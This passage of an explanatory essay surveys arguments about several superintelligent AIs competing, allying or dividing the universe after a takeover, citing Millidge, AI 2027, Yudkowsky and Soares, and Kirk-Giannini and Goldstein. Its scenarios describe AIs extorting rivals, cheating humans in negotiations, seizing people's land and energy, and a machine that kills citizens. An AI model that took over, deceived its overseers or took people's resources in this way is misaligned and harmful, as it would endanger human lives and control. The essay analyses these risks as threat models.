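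Even people who are hopeful about bargaining worry about threats. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought argue that trade could help bring about a mostly great future. But Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that some groups might carry out threats to create things that others consider terrible, which could make the future worse than nothing. It also warns that power could become too concentrated for trade to happen. These concerns are about many kinds of groups after superintelligence arrives, so they apply only partly to a contest between two AIs. Still, they suggest that avoiding war wouldn't be enough for a good outcome, since one side could extort what it wants without a fight.

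### Many AIs and shifting alliances

In January 2026, Millidge leaned towards a future in which several AIs of roughly similar power last for a long time, partly because a short lead gives little advantage unless AIs improve very quickly. If two AIs improve at the same rate and one is four weeks ahead, it is 16 times as capable as the other if capability doubles every week, but only about 11 per cent more capable if it doubles every six months. Developers currently need around three to six months to train a successor, which suggests the slower rate, but Millidge accepts that an AI might find ways to improve without retraining.

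A small lead could still grow if having more resources made it easier to gain more. Millidge responds by pointing to strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which players build rival empires. When people play against each other, the weaker players usually join forces against the leader. Similarly, if one AI had 40 units of power and three others had 20 each, the leader could beat any one of them but would face 60 if they united.

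In these games, the players often end up in two nearly equal alliances that stay at war. So a lasting balance of power needn't be peaceful. But the games reward relative power, whereas real AIs might simply want more matter and energy. Millidge therefore thinks they could escape the stalemate by dividing the universe according to their strength.

Millidge's argument about alliances doesn't apply when there are only two superintelligences, because the weaker one has no third to ally with. The leader might not need to destroy its rival. Millidge suggests the leader could claim most of the universe by stopping others from launching spacecraft, though it might have to keep this up for thousands or even millions of years. He calls confident predictions about any of this "foolhardy".

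### Why peace between AIs need not be good for people

If A and B divide 100 units according to what each could get by fighting, people can claim a share only if they could also win something or make a war more damaging. Suppose people were certain to lose but could first destroy 0.1 units' worth of resources. A and B would have no reason to offer them more than about 0.1 units to give up peacefully, unless one of the AIs cared about them. In the scenarios, what happens to people depends almost entirely on whether A or B cares about them.

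| Settlement | Does an AI in the deal serve any humans? | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, first ending | No | They all die |
| *AI 2027*, second ending | Yes, the stronger one | They survive under a world government that the United States controls |
| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* | Yes, one of three | They survive but lose three-quarters of space |

An AI that broke its promises to people might not lose the trust of other AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares note that we don't consider a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his hens, and AIs could similarly respect each other's property and ignore ours. European powers did something similar in Africa. They often fought each other, yet they divided much of the continent among themselves without a general war and with little regard for the people who lived there.

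Joining the negotiations might not help people either. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they could tell a trustworthy design for a joint successor from one that would cheat them. In the first ending of *AI 2027*, both governments welcome the machine that later kills their citizens.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* uses comparative advantage to explain why people might still have something to trade with an AI that is better than them at every task. If such an AI wanted to find prime numbers and had a limited number of chips, every chip it used to control a robot would be one it couldn't use to find primes. It could therefore gain by paying people to do the robot's work, even if they did it worse.

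The argument shows that an AI could gain from trading with people, but not that trading would gain it more than taking their resources. Suppose a person's work frees enough computing power to find 1,000 primes a day, while the land and electricity the person uses would let the AI find 5,000. The AI would do better to take them unless something stopped it. A second AI might stop it if it had its own reasons to protect people or wanted to keep its rival from growing.

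### Whether several AIs would be safer than one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that people would be safer with several superintelligences than with one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI takes over, people have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If many AIs survive, about a tenth of them will share humanity's values, which might be enough to protect people. People might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

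If each AI independently has a 10 per cent chance of being on humanity's side, the chance that at least one is on humanity's side is 19 per cent with two AIs and about 65 per cent with ten. The average share of AIs on humanity's side is 10 per cent in both cases. Having several AIs makes people more likely to get something but less likely to get everything, which is a good trade-off if survival matters most.

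These figures assume that each AI's values are independent of the others'. If companies train their AIs in similar ways, the same mistake could affect all of them, and ten AIs might be little safer than one.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make an exception for persistent conflict, in which people could die as bystanders even if many of the AIs were on their side. They accept that a single AI might be the safer gamble if such conflict were likely enough. Suppose people survive only if at least one AI is on their side and the AIs don't fight a war that kills everyone. Two AIs would then be safer than one only if the chance of such a war were below about 47 per cent.
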